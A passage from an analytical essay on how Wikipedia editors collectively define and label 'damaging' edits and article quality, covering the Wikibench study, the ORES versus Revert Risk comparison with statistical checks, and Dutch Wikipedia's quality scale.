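If the third editor is unsure, the numbers become 1, 1 and −0.5, with an average of 0.5. The squared distances from the average are 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and the score is its square root, about 0.71. The edit moves down the list, which is reasonable if a hesitant objection needs less debate than a firm one.

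Other combinations give less intuitive results.

| Labels on the edit | Score |
|---|---|
| One "damaging", one "not damaging", both confident | 1.00 |
| Nine "damaging", one "not damaging", all confident | 0.60 |
| One "damaging", one "not damaging", both unsure | 0.50 |
| Three "damaging", one of them unsure | 0.24 |
| A single label | 0 |

An edit on which two unsure editors disagree ranks below one on which a single editor disagrees with nine others, although the unsure pair probably need more help. An edit that three editors all label "damaging" scores above zero if one of them is unsure. An edit with a single label scores the same as one on which ten people confidently agree, so editors need the separate button for edits with few labels. These quirks do little harm in a sorting tool, but they would matter if someone used the score to measure how divided a community is.

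When they analysed the finished dataset, Kuo and colleagues separated disagreement from confidence. They coded every label as +1 or −1, regardless of how sure the editor was, and then plotted the standard deviation against the share of low-confidence labels. Both versions of the three-editor example have a standard deviation of 0.94 under this coding, but the share of low-confidence labels is zero in one and a third in the other.

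| | Labellers mostly confident | Labellers mostly unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disagreement** | Clear case | Borderline case on which editors still agree |
| **High disagreement** | Probably a real difference in view | Probably an ambiguous edit |

Most edits with more than one label were clear cases. Kuo and colleagues give an example of genuine disagreement, an edit that split one link into two. Some participants called it damaging because it broke a style guideline. Others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was not strictly mandatory. Participants sometimes remained unsure about borderline cases even after discussion, so they wanted a way to mark the primary label as low-confidence. Wikibench records confidence only for individual labels.

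The distinction is useful to anyone testing a model, because a wrong answer on a clear case is more worrying than one on an edit that puzzled experienced patrollers. But confident disagreement can also come from a missing fact. A participant in Italy could not understand why the primary label was "damaging" for an edit that added a picture to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee. The participant agreed after reading a note from someone in Singapore, who explained that the picture included a company logo and violated copyright. Without the note, their confident and opposite labels would have looked like a difference in values.

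### Participants rewrite the definition of "damaging"

Twelve editors tried Wikibench on English Wikipedia for a week. Kuo and colleagues gave them a one-sentence definition for each question. They defined the damage label as showing whether an edit "causes damage to the article or not", without specifying what counts as damage.

Early in the week, two participants gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to an article that already had too many. Four more found the edit through the campaign page. One wrote that overlinking made the text harder to read, especially in a section that was already 80 percent links. Another agreed that it was overlinking, "but that's not really damaging the article". A third opened a discussion on the edit's talk page, and five participants replied. One of them welcomed differences of opinion as the basis for reaching consensus, but the group still wanted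 a common definition to start from.

The participant who had seen no real damage then raised the question on the campaign's talk page, under the heading "What means 'damaging'/'not damaging' in general?" After further discussion, the participants replaced both definitions.

| Point at issue | Original definition | Participants' definition |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge damage | Whether the edit causes damage | Compare the article before and after the edit |
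| A better edit was possible | Not covered | Ignore what else the editor could have done |
| The article is neither better nor worse | Not covered | Not damaging |
| False information in good style | Not covered | Damaging, if one can verify that it is false |
| How to judge intent | Whether the editor acted in good or bad faith | Good faith if the editor could plausibly have meant to improve the article |
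| No clear evidence of intent | Not covered | Presume good faith until there is a concrete reason not to |

In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the participants turned a loose background concept into something closer to a systematized one. With their definition, editors in the overlinking dispute could still have disagreed about whether the extra links made the article worse, but they would have been arguing about the article and its readers rather than the meaning of "damaging".

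Under the new rules, intent is easy to judge for the town edit, since the newcomer could plausibly have meant to update the figure. Damage is still hard to judge because the article lost a source but may have gained a more accurate number, and the definition includes no guidance on weighing one against the other. The newcomer's failure to rewrite the whole paragraph does not count as damage under the definition.

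Kuo and colleagues say they had not expected participants to revise the definitions. They had asked everyone to take part in at least three discussions a day, so the amount of discussion is weak evidence of how much volunteers would discuss unprompted. The participants' choice to discuss the definitions is better evidence of what volunteers would do on their own, because nobody had told them to move from one disputed edit to the rules for all edits.

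The participants clarified two concepts but added none. The form kept its two questions, which the ORES team had developed years earlier, and still offered no label for missing sources or for the likely effect of a revert on a newcomer. The clearest gain in coverage is the rule about well-written falsehoods. A labeller who judged only style and formatting would have accepted them, and a model trained or tested on those labels could have missed them without scoring lower.

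### Hidden edits and the data statement

Wikipedia's administrators can hide an edit from public view, for example because it contains a gross insult, private details or copied text. Midway through the week, four participants came across entity pages for edits that administrators had hidden after somebody labelled them. Only participants with administrator rights could still read these edits.

One participant wondered about labelling all the hidden edits as damaging or bad-faith. Another argued that a dataset for training and evaluating AI should be "entirely transparent". The group decided to leave the hidden edits out, and a participant who was an administrator renamed the pages so that the main table would no longer include them. Participants also added a section to the campaign page that listed the removed edits and explained how to report others.

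Removing hidden edits leaves out some of the most harmful edits that Wikipedia receives, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model would catch them. Kuo and colleagues, as outsiders, had made the same choice when they selected old Wiki Labels edits for their study, excluding 127 that administrators had hidden. Participation added a public debate about the decision and a record of what was removed.

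One participant also asked on the campaign's talk page how useful the dataset could be when damaging and bad-faith edits were "significantly overrepresented". The objection is sound because a patrol tool tested on these edits would show much higher precision than it would on Wikipedia's ordinary traffic.

After the researchers explained how someone might use the data, the participants wrote a data statement, a notice of the dataset's limits. It restricts use on Wikipedia to the Wikibench project unless editors first establish "a strong consensus" for another use. It also warns that the data may be unsuitable for many purposes and is not a representative sample of edits to English Wikipedia.

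The statement describes itself as a "local consensus", Wikipedia's term for an agreement among a few editors, in this case twelve, which cannot override the wider community. Other editors, including those who had never heard of Wikibench, would have a say in any proposal to use the labels to tune a patrol filter.

Outside Wikipedia, the restriction has little force. Kuo and colleagues repeat the statement on GitHub, where they released the dataset, but they published the files under CC0, which waives copyright, so a company would not need anyone's permission to train a model on the labels. Communities that use Mukurtu, the archive platform Jo and Gebru describe, have more control because they decide who may see their materials.

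### Learning from senior editors, or following them

Wikibench's entity pages show who gave each label, which worried one participant because if the "big guys" went one way, "then maybe the small guys will follow". This participant had made about 900 edits on English Wikipedia, the fewest of the twelve, while the most active had made 48,000.

The plug-in gives patrollers some protection from the influence of other people's answers, because it shows whether their label matches the primary one only after they submit it. But participants also added many labels from the entity pages, where everyone else's answers were already visible. They could also change their individual labels later, and one participant said that most discussions ended when someone decided the other person had the better argument and switched sides. The final labels may therefore show less disagreement than there was at first.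 Similarly, the annotators of anti-autistic language dropped a distinction once they began working as a group.

Other participants valued the same openness. One, who had hardly spoken to other patrollers before the study and was sometimes quite unsure about a patrolling decision, found it "very enlightening" to have a more experienced editor explain why they had reached a different conclusion. Another thought the discussions helped patrollers agree on what they should usually revert and what needed more care. A third found that people stayed calm because the argument was "nothing personal". One participant drew the opposite lesson from the visible names, saying that it had helped discussion to show where each editor stood in a system where no single user could force the primary label.

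All of this comes from exit interviews in which Wikibench's creators questioned participants, who may have been polite. The researchers offered payment, although some participants turned it down. There is even less evidence for the worry about senior editors, which rests on one person's remark about what might happen. Kuo and colleagues describe no case in which it did. But they also had no way to detect it, because an editor ends up with the senior colleague's label whether they learn from that colleague or merely defer to them.

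The coffee picture looks like a case of learning, because the note gave a reason the other editor could check. A well-known username beside the word "damaging" gives no reason. Wikibench could reduce the risk by hiding other people's labels on the entity page until an editor has submitted their own. Editors could still compare and debate their labels afterwards.

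## What the Wikibench field study showed

The twelve editors who tried Wikibench built a dataset of 757 edits in about a week. Kuo and colleagues then asked five other editors to judge some of the labels, and used the dataset to compare ORES with its successor, Revert Risk.

### Twelve editors and at least 1,200 labels

Kuo and colleagues advertised the study on English Wikipedia's general discussion board, on Reddit and on Discord, and left messages for editors who were actively patrolling. The twelve who joined lived in nine countries. Ten of them patrolled every day, though four had only started patrolling in the past few months.

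Each participant had an hour's introduction and then had to submit at least ten labels and join at least three discussions a day, on five days of the week. Participants received $30 for the introduction, $20 for each of the five days and $20 for an exit interview, or $150 in total. Everyone submitted more than the required 50 labels, and half submitted more than 150, so the group produced at least 1,200. Because the pay did not rise with the number of labels, the extra labels are fairly good evidence that participants found the work worthwhile.

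Of the edits participants added while all twelve were active, 79 percent received labels from at least two people. Participants began leaving after their exit interviews, and edits added later got less attention. Across the whole dataset the share was 57 percent, so about 325 edits had a "consensus" label that came from only one person. The 57 percent includes 90 old edits that the researchers deliberately gave to two people each. Of the other 667 edits, only about half had a second label.

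In the primary labels, 61 percent of the edits were damaging and 48 percent were in bad faith. At least 13 percent of the dataset, about 100 edits, must therefore be damaging edits made in good faith, like the newcomer's change to the town's population.

### Five other editors judge the disputed labels

To find out whether Wikibench's labels reflected consensus better than those from Wiki Labels, Kuo and colleagues needed edits labeled in both systems. They sorted 4,262 edits from an old Wiki Labels dataset into three groups and drew 30 from each.

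| Group | Edits available | Edits drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller had marked the answer "unsure" | 365 | 30 |
| The labeller was confident, but the edit's fate on Wikipedia contradicted the label | 660 | 30 |
| All others | 3,237 | 30 |

An edit that a volunteer had called damaging but nobody ever reverted would belong in the second group. Each field study participant labelled 15 of the 90 edits during the introduction, without knowing that the researchers had plans for those edits. The edits then went through Wikibench like any others. By the end, 33 had a primary label that differed from the old one. The labels differed on damage for 27 edits and on intent for 18, including 12 that differed on both.

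Five editors who had been interested in the field study but unavailable that week judged the 33 edits without knowing what either system had recorded. They used an ordinary wiki page with a column for each person's label, two columns for the group's consensus and a talk page for discussion.

Each question has only two answers, so when the two systems disagreed on a label, the panel's consensus had to match exactly one of them. It tended to match Wikibench. With so few edits, a modest lead could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good, Wikibench would still match the panel on 17 or more of the 27 damage disputes about one time in eight, but on 20 or more only about one time in a hundred.

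The panel did not look at the 57 edits on which the systems agreed, and both could be wrong about some of those. The systems disagreed on 33 of the 90 sampled edits, a much higher proportion than in a random sample, because the two difficult groups supplied two thirds of the sample but make up less than a quarter of the 4,262 edits. For example, if half the edits in each difficult group and a tenth of the rest changed label, 33 edits would change in the sample, or about 37 percent, but only about 20 percent would change in the full collection.

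The researchers' choice of edits also put Wiki Labels at a disadvantage. In the second group, another Wikipedian had already acted against the recorded label, so careless labels are probably more common there than in Wiki Labels as a whole. A new set of labels with just as many mistakes overall, but scattered at random, would look better on those edits.

Besides holding discussions, Wikibench participants and the panel could both normally see who had made an edit, which Wiki Labels had hidden. They were also working on Wikipedia in the same year, whereas the old labels reflected the standards of an earlier period. For these reasons, the two groups might have agreed with each other even without discussion.

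One could test whether discussion improved the labels by comparing the panel's answers with the first label each edit received in Wikibench, before any debate. If the first labels matched the panel as often as the final ones did, discussion added little. Wikibench's pages keep a history of every change, so the comparison is still possible.

All five panel members were experienced editors, with between 6,600 and 55,000 edits each. The study gives reasonable support to the claim that, on contested edits, Wikibench's labels are closer than those from Wiki Labels to what a second group of experienced editors would decide. Newcomers whose edits patrollers had reverted might have decided differently.

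### ORES and Revert Risk swap places

ORES's damage model was trained on volunteers' labels, and Revert Risk was trained on past reverts. The Wikimedia Foundation said in *Develop a ML-based service to predict reverts on Wikipedia(s)* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2022) that Revert Risk was meant to help patrollers find "revisions that might be reverted".

Revert Risk's developers also tested it on reverts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes the multilingual version, which is meant to predict whether a revision will be reverted, and compares it with existing models on that task. According to the Foundation's documentation, which Kuo and colleagues quote, Revert Risk "is outperforming ORES in almost all scenarios" if one treats ORES's scores as predictions of reverts.

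On Wikibench's damage labels, the order of the two models was reversed, with ORES scoring an AUC of 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79. ORES therefore correctly ranked about five more of every hundred pairs of one damaging and one harmless edit.

One edit in the dataset shows how the two tests can give different results. An editor was removing vandalism from an article, and the vandal kept reverting the repair. The Wikibench participants labelled the repair as not damaging, and ORES classified it the same way. Revert Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be reverted. A test based on reverts counts that prediction as a success, but a patroller who relied on it would have pursued the editor who was repairing the article.

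Kuo and colleagues think such cases explain why Revert Risk was more likely to flag harmless edits. Their evidence for this pattern is a map that places similar edits close together, with a line for each model separating the edits it flags from those it doesn't. To draw the lines, they used the thresholds that gave each model its highest accuracy on this same dataset (0.381 for ORES and 0.6513 for Revert Risk). The lines only approximate the models' behavior, so the AUC figures are better evidence.

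In the exit interviews, participants could compare both models' scores with the primary labels, ten random edits at a time. One noticed an edit that three people had hesitantly called damaging, and suggested that their doubt "might be why it wasn't picked up by the AI". The AUC comparison used only the primary labels, so a mistake on an edit everyone was unsure about counted as much as a mistake on an obvious one. Because it also left out the intent labels, it did not test how well either model separates vandals from well-meaning newcomers.

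### Could the gap be chance?

Kuo and colleagues give the two AUCs without a margin of error. The following estimate is not theirs. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUC of *A*, measured on *n*₁ damaging and *n*₀ harmless edits, is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀).

About 462 of the 757 edits (61 percent) were damaging (*n*₁), and about 295 were not (*n*₀). The standard error is 0.014 for ORES and 0.016 for Revert Risk.

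If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.014² + 0.016²), or about 0.021, and the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. But both models scored the same edits, and many of those edits were probably hard for both, which makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 0.02 to 0.08.

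The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it could be as small as 0.04 because the published figures are rounded. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct and that the edits were drawn at random from a larger collection of similar edits.

### Other explanations for ORES's win

Each model did better on the kind of label it was built to predict. ORES was trained on answers to the same question used in Wikibench, and Revert Risk had the equivalent advantage in the Foundation's test because it was both trained and tested on reverts. The people running the tests also had a stake in the results. Halfaker, who had led ORES, co-authored Wikibench, and the Foundation was promoting its own new model.

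ORES's win is still meaningful despite the shared concept. If patrollers want to find damage, a model that has learned to find damage ought to have an edge, and the Foundation's test could not reveal that edge. But the shared concept limits what the comparison can prove about Wikibench, because labels from volunteers working alone, as in Wiki Labels, might have favoured ORES just as much. The result is good evidence for using deliberate labels instead of reverts, but hardly any evidence that editors need to discuss those labels.

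ORES may also have been trained on some of the test edits. The 90 older edits came from Wiki Labels, which supplied ORES's training labels, and Kuo and colleagues do not say whether ORES was trained on these edits or whether they left them out of the comparison. These edits make up only 12 percent of the dataset, but they appear in between 20 and 31 percent of all damaging–harmless pairs, depending on how many of them are damaging.

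Prior exposure could explain the whole gap of 0.05 only if it had raised ORES's success on those pairs by between 16 and 26 percentage points. That seems unlikely, especially since 27 of the 90 edits now had the opposite damage label, and having learned the old label would have lowered ORES's success on those.

The same 90 edits put Revert Risk at a disadvantage. The researchers had picked 30 of them because what happened to each edit on Wikipedia contradicted the volunteer's label. Where Wikibench's participants agreed with that volunteer, a model that predicted reverts perfectly would be marked wrong. Rerunning both models on the remaining 667 edits would solve both problems, and the data needed is public.

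A more serious problem is how the other edits were selected. Patrollers open edits that look suspicious, so the harmless edits they labelled were probably harder to recognise as harmless than most. That may partly explain why ORES's AUC was 0.84 on this dataset and 0.923 in its own team's test. If Revert Risk is worse on suspicious edits but better on the much more numerous routine ones, it might come out ahead again on a random sample.

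Participants may also have found edits through the Recent Changes filters that use ORES's scores. If so, many of the harmless edits in the dataset would be ones ORES had wrongly flagged, which would lower its AUC. If participants trusted ORES's warnings when labeling edits, its AUC would rise. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

### How the mix of edits changes precision

The participants' data statement warned that the dataset was not a representative sample. In a test by its own team, ORES's English model caught 55.5 percent of damaging edits and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of harmless ones. Even if those two rates stayed the same, the model's precision would vary greatly with the share of damaging edits in the sample.

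| Per 10,000 edits | ORES's test set, 3.8% damaging | Wikibench's mix, 61% damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 382 | 6,100 |
| Damaging edits flagged | 212 | 3,383 |
| Harmless edits flagged | 367 | 149 |
| Precision | 37% | 96% |

The model is equally good in both columns. On ordinary traffic, nearly two out of three flags would send a patroller to a harmless edit, while on a dataset with Wikibench's mix, about 96 percent of flags would be correct. The real figure for Wikibench's edits would probably be lower, because harmless edits that look suspicious should trigger more false alarms than routine ones do.

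The proportion of damaging to harmless edits in a dataset doesn't affect AUC, because AUC always compares one damaging edit with one harmless edit. Wikibench's dataset can therefore help editors choose between two models or study their mistakes. A patroller who wants to know how many false alarms to expect on a normal evening would need a random sample of edits, or would have to correct for the proportion of damaging edits, as ORES did.

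### No repeat, and more work for Revert Risk

Nobody seems to have repeated the field study. Kuo's list of publications up to 2025 includes *PolicyCraft*, a system that helps groups design policies by discussing cases, but no second trial of Wikibench. Several of Wikibench's creators later studied how communities form shared concepts (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*).

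The Foundation, meanwhile, has expanded Revert Risk's role through Automoderator, a tool that Wikipedia communities can configure to undo edits automatically using the model's scores. Before building it, one of its designers had more than ten volunteers, working in several languages, try out the model in spreadsheets. According to Wikimedia Design, the aim was to help them understand the model and to get their approval. Spanish Wikipedians had no such chance to object before PatruBOT began reverting their edits.

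The same account describes the targets as edits "likely to be damaging". But the model's draft documentation, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, gives the goal as detecting revisions that might be reverted, whether or not the editor acted in good faith. This difference matters more for Automoderator than for a patrol filter, because Automoderator undoes edits without a person looking at them first.

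Wikibench's dataset is also too small to check a tool of this kind. Suppose 3.8 percent of edits are damaging and a bot catches 30 percent of those. To reach the precision of 0.9 that Halfaker and Geiger recommend for bots, it can revert at most about one harmless edit in 760. Wikibench's participants labelled about 295 edits as harmless. Both a bot at that limit and one that reverts harmless edits twice as often would be expected to make less than one mistake on them.

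On 19 November 2025, an update to Automoderator let each wiki choose between the language-agnostic and multilingual versions of Revert Risk, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The update switched the tool off until a local administrator turned it back on, so communities kept some control over whether to use it. In 2026, Foundation staff were setting up separate public feeds of predictions from these two models and from a third for Wikidata, according to a Phabricator discussion.

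Reverts are still the usual source of correct answers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) introduces a dataset for predicting which changes to Wikidata people will revert, and presents its model as intended for detecting vandalism. It warns against relying too heavily on automated detection and checks for bias against anonymous users. A model tested on reverts would still get credit for flagging an editor whose repairs to an article were reverted in an edit war.

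In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied edits to the pages of American politicians around the 2024 presidential election, using both revert-risk predictions and manual annotations. They used annotations of more than 1,700 edits, over twice as many as the Wikibench participants had labelled.

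## Dutch Wikipedia: defining article quality while building a model of it

Participants in the Wikibench trial rewrote a definition of "damaging" that researchers had given them, but Dutch Wikipedians who wanted a model to grade their articles had no definition to start from. They had a word for the worst articles, *beginnetje* ("little beginning"), and one for the best, *etalage* ("shop window"), but no agreed levels between the two. Halfaker and colleagues describe how editors worked out the missing levels while engineers built a model to apply them and rebuilt it twice. The project began as an attempt to build a useful tool and only later became a case study, so it has no comparison group.

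### Why Dutch editors refused the English scale

Halfaker met the Dutch editors at a Wikimedia hackathon in May 2019, where they asked what it would take to get a quality model like the English one. In *Build article quality model for Dutch Wikipedia*, Halfaker, writing under his username Halfak (2019), found no written Dutch scale and suggested defining one or translating the English grades. Ciell, an editor, replied that the community had voted down a quality scale in 2006 and that a working group formed a year later had made little progress. Editors had been discussing the subject since 2004.

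The Dutch editors did not want a translation, citing cultural differences between the two communities and different guidelines for writing articles. They also wanted to arrive at a definition themselves. Halfaker and colleagues connect this with political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

When a Dutch collaborator raised the idea of a quality model in May 2020 in De Kroeg ("the café"), the wiki's central discussion page, some editors doubted that AI could recognise quality and feared losing control of the content to it. They also brought up recent trouble with bad bots, and software that the Wikimedia Foundation had "imposed" on them. They agreed to an experiment in which only editors who opted in would see the predictions.

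### Three versions of the scale

The engineers and their Dutch collaborators began with a scale they all knew was too simple, hoping that editors would find it easier to correct than to invent a good one themselves. The first version reused the two existing labels as grades A and E and based the grades between them on whatever was available in the wiki's records. Later versions changed mainly these middle grades.

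| Grade | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *Etalage* | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| B | Former *etalage* articles and a list of "rough diamonds" | Clearer definition | Refined |
| C | 3,000 to 5,000 bytes of text | Needs an infobox | Also needs a source, loosely defined |
| D | Articles that had lost their *beginnetje* tag | Needs at least one source | No longer needs a source |
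| E | *Beginnetje* | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose a Dutch article about a small town is 4,000 bytes long and has an infobox (the panel of key facts beside an article) but no source. The first scale grades it C because of its length. The second grades it E, alongside one-line stubs, because every grade above E requires a source. The third raises it to D. A model that grades the article E is therefore right only under the second scale, even though the article hasn't changed.

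### What editors wrote about the first 100 predictions

The engineers ran the first model on every article in a June 2021 copy of Dutch Wikipedia and picked 20 at random from each predicted grade, because a random sample from the whole wiki would have contained mostly poor articles. They posted the 100 predictions on a wiki page and invited editors to comment freely, without a form.

Many comments were about the grading scale as much as the model. One editor would have given a D to an article that the model had graded C, because the article relied on a summary and had only one source. But the editor wondered whether it did, strictly speaking, meet the criteria for C. If it did, the problem was with the criteria, which the model had applied correctly.

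Another editor thought an article graded D belonged at the bottom of E because its two sources were inaccessible and uninformative and its editing was clumsy. A third objected that E was meant for real stubs "unless we find a (measurable) way" to include bad articles and agree on it.

Editors also noticed that the model ignored infoboxes and that the sample included pages that contained only a list, such as a list of Middlesbrough FC players. The engineers improved how the model tracked infoboxes and references, and the editors wrote the second scale.

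### Three editors label each article and disagree on 56

To collect labels under the new definitions, the engineers used the second model to choose 100 articles (25 it graded B, 50 C and 25 D) and loaded them into Wiki Labels. They left out A and E because nobody disputed those grades. They required labels from three editors for each article instead of the usual one.

All three labels matched on 44 of the 100 articles. On each of the other 56, at most two matched, so two labels chosen at random from the same article would agree somewhere between 44 and 63 percent of the time. Disagreement would probably be lower across Dutch Wikipedia as a whole, because this sample left out the easy grades and took half its articles from the grade that the engineers trusted least.

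A volunteer asked the labellers about the rule that every article graded above E must have at least one source. Several said they had applied it very strictly. Some older articles cited their source only in an edit comment, which readers of the article don't see, so articles that otherwise looked good had received low grades. One editor suggested moving the requirement up a grade, while another defended it as a good reflection of quality. The group decided to require a source from C upwards and to accept a general one, listed under a heading such as "literature" or "external link".

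The disputed articles then needed final labels. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Halfaker's fallback, in case editors were tired of labelling, was to take the highest of each article's three labels. This would have overruled the strict labellers everywhere, even where they had marked an article down for something other than its sources. Halfaker and colleagues report that editors instead agreed on labels through discussion, using the third scale.

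### How much 80.8 percent accuracy can establish

The engineers trained the third model on 160 articles, 32 from each grade. They report an accuracy of 80.8 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five equally common grades.

Halfaker and colleagues do not mention a separate test set. They may have used cross-validation, as ORES did. No whole number of correct answers out of 160 comes to 80.8 percent, so the figure may be an average of several rounds or be adjusted for how common each grade is.

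If the 160 tests are independent, the 80.8 percent accuracy has a standard error of √(0.808 × 0.192/160), or about 0.031, and a 95 percent interval of about 75 to 87 percent. For a single grade with 32 articles and the same accuracy, the interval would be about 67 to 94 percent, which is too wide to tell a good grader of C articles from a mediocre one.

The overall accuracy of 80.8 percent also combines easy grades with hard ones. The examples of A and E came from tags that editors had long used, and a showpiece article (A) looks very different from a stub (E). Halfaker and colleagues don't give results by grade, but if the model got all 64 of those examples right, it needed only about 65 of the other 96 to reach 80.8 percent. Its accuracy on B, C and D, the grades that the project existed to define, would then have been 68 percent.

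The score also cannot show that the third scale is better than the first, because a model could score higher on a worse definition that was easier to apply. The length rule for C is an extreme case, since a program can apply it perfectly. The labels came from a group that had just discussed and revised the rules together, so a high score means that the model can often reproduce that group's grades. Testing whether other Dutch editors would give the same grades would require asking them.

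### The strange-ducks page and the tool coach

The editors and engineers nonetheless agreed that the model was good enough to try out. The engineers wrote a gadget that shows an article's predicted grade under its title, beside links to the article, and throughout its edit history. If a vandal deletes most of a page, the predicted grade drops suddenly in the history.

Ciell Brusse, an administrator on Dutch Wikipedia and a co-author of the case study, became the project's "tool coach", a volunteer who handles communication between a program's users and its developers. Brusse set up a page called "vreemde eenden in de bijt", which Halfaker and colleagues translate as "strange duck in the pond", a Dutch expression for things that don't belong. Editors used the page to list predictions they found wrong or surprising. Each week Brusse discussed the new reports with the editors in Dutch, then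 gave the developers a summary and explained why editors found a prediction odd.

Patrollers' list of ORES's mistakes on Italian Wikipedia had been used to find bugs in a model. Halfaker and colleagues also used the Dutch reports to find faults in the guideline. In their procedure, they compare a surprising prediction with the written guideline, then ask whether editors still think the guideline is right.

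| Does the guideline support the prediction? | Is the guideline right? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Fix the model |
| Yes | No | Fix the guideline, then the model |
| Yes | Yes | Correct the editor's understanding, or explain the guideline better |

In March 2022, Halfaker reported that the Dutch model did not seem to count an article's images correctly. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a newer version of the code found five image links in an article where the other count had been one. This was a simple case for fixing the model, and it required no discussion of what makes a good article. The source rule was a fault in the guideline, because the strict labellers had followed it correctly and the group disliked the results. If an editor complains that a beautifully written article without any source got only a D, the others can point to the rule and explain why they want it.

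The last outcome could easily become an excuse to tell critics they have misunderstood. The procedure guards against this only if critics can also question the guideline, as the editors who discussed the source rule did.

The three outcomes leave out the case where a prediction conflicts with a bad guideline and happens to be right. Suppose the second model had given the unsourced town article a D because of its length and infobox. The rule at the time required an E, but the editors soon decided that D was better. In that case they should keep the prediction and change the rule, but carefully, because they might have been swayed by seeing a plausible grade on the screen.

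### How a model and a concept shape each other

Halfaker and colleagues argue that a community's rules and the model trained to follow them influence each other, a process they call the collective meaning cycle. Developers usually treat the rules as fixed and try to make the model follow them. In the cycle, editors start with a shared but partly unspoken sense of what a good article is. They write policies to express it and guidelines to apply the policies, and engineers train a model on labels that follow the guidelines. Some of the meaning is lost or distorted at each step. When editors using the model find a bad prediction, they can trace the fault back to the guideline, the policy or their own shared understanding, and change it there.

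The source rule is their best evidence. It had seemed reasonable on paper, but editors changed it after seeing how it affected particular articles. The editors also produced a working scale in about a year and a half, after 15 years of failed attempts. Brusse credits the repeated audits, which kept people engaged and shifted the discussion from whether a definition was correct to whether it was useful.

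The Dutch case doesn't show that the model was necessary. The disagreement over sources became apparent when three people labelled the same articles, which they could have done without any predictions. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a case-based system that helps groups work out whether they disagree about a policy's wording or about how to handle a case. The Dutch procedure similarly separates a badly written rule from a real difference of opinion. Perhaps Dutch editors mainly needed examples and a persistent organiser, though the model did supply the examples with little effort and gave people a practical reason to finish the scale.

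### Drift towards what a model can count

If a model can change a community's concept of quality, it can also make that concept worse. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites work by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they interact with a model's outputs. The change may come from a discovery, as when editors notice that a rule excludes good articles, but people may also come to value whatever the model can detect.

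Wikipedia's article-quality models detect mostly structure, such as the number of sections and references and whether there is an infobox. Ross (2026) writes in *WikiAnnotate* that the Foundation's model cannot judge the quality or accuracy of the writing, or tell an experienced editor's work from an AI-generated imitation. In 2022, the official ORES documentation stated that the model did not evaluate writing or tone, but that it worked very well in practice because many structural features seemed to correlate strongly with both. That correlation will weaken if editors add headings and footnotes to raise a grade, or if a chatbot adds them automatically. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a dashboard for student editors once used ORES to recommend the changes most likely to raise an article's predicted quality.

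Some of what happened on Dutch Wikipedia fits this worry. In the first audit, editors complained about clumsy prose and uninformative sources. Halfaker and colleagues list two new requirements for the second scale, an infobox and a source, and a program can count both. The editor who wanted to keep badly written articles out of E until someone found a "measurable" way to include them set aside a real concern about quality, at least partly because nobody could measure it.

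Other evidence points the opposite way. After the audit, the engineers improved the detection of unsourced text and added a count of list items, so editors' concerns also changed what the model measured. The editors then loosened the source rule. Basque editors had earlier asked for the removal of a feature that improved their model's test score, because they thought it distorted the grades. Editors also need not have a model in mind to want checkable rules, since three volunteers trying to grade articles consistently will find it easier to agree on whether an infobox is there than on whether the prose is clumsy.

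The editors could clearly resist the model, but they may still have defined quality too narrowly. A fair test would compare the third scale's ratings with the choices of editors who had never seen the model's predictions. These editors would pick the better article from pairs of similarly structured articles, one well written and one badly written. If both articles in a pair usually get the same rating, the scale leaves out something editors care about.

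### Drift towards the few who took part

Halfaker and colleagues write that Brusse gathered "a small community" of collaborators, but do not say how many. The Dutch community as a whole had voted against a scale in 2006. In 2020, participants in a discussion in De Kroeg approved an experiment, and the collaborators then wrote the new scale. Halfaker and colleagues report no later vote on it. The group may have succeeded where earlier ones failed partly because people who disliked grading articles did not take part.

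The strange-ducks page probably did little to bring in editors who feared losing control to AI. Editors were most likely to find an odd prediction if they had switched the gadget on, and those who feared AI had the least reason to do so. The page could therefore show what users disliked about the model's grades, but not how many editors objected to having grades at all.

In the project's favour, it ran on public wiki pages where anyone could comment, and editors who didn't want the predictions never had to see them. A minority does less harm by defining quality for its own optional tool than by defining it for everyone. That defence would fail if other people treated the scale as Dutch Wikipedia's official view, for instance to test a new model or decide which articles need work.

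The group's decisions are also easy to reverse in principle. In July 2021 Halfaker pointed out on Wikimedia Phabricator that if editors redefine a grade, they need only review the 50 to 75 training articles in each grade, correct the labels and retrain the model. But editors depend on engineers to deploy the new version. By early 2022 Halfaker had lost permission to copy updated models into the Foundation's system, and ORES was getting a new release only about every six months. In September 2023 Brusse reported that scripts running on Wikipedia, such as the gadget, could no longer get predictions from ORES.

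## Past edits, paid experts and suggested tags: three other ways to label Wikimedia content

The Dutch editors chose what to measure, wrote the definition and supplied the labels. Volunteers had less say in three other projects. A benchmark from the University of Michigan uses past edits to test whether language models can apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. WikiAnnotate pays experienced editors to assess articles. Computer-Aided Tagging asked volunteers on Wikimedia Commons, the image library that all Wikipedias share, to confirm labels that a Google model had generated.

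| | Neutrality benchmark | WikiAnnotate | Computer-Aided Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Researchers, from editors' past edits | Apparently the research team | Whatever contributors uploaded |
| **Concept** | Editors' policy, which researchers narrowed to wording | Research team | Wikimedia Foundation |
| **Definition** | Editors' policy text | Research team, drawing on Wikipedia's standards | No agreed definition |
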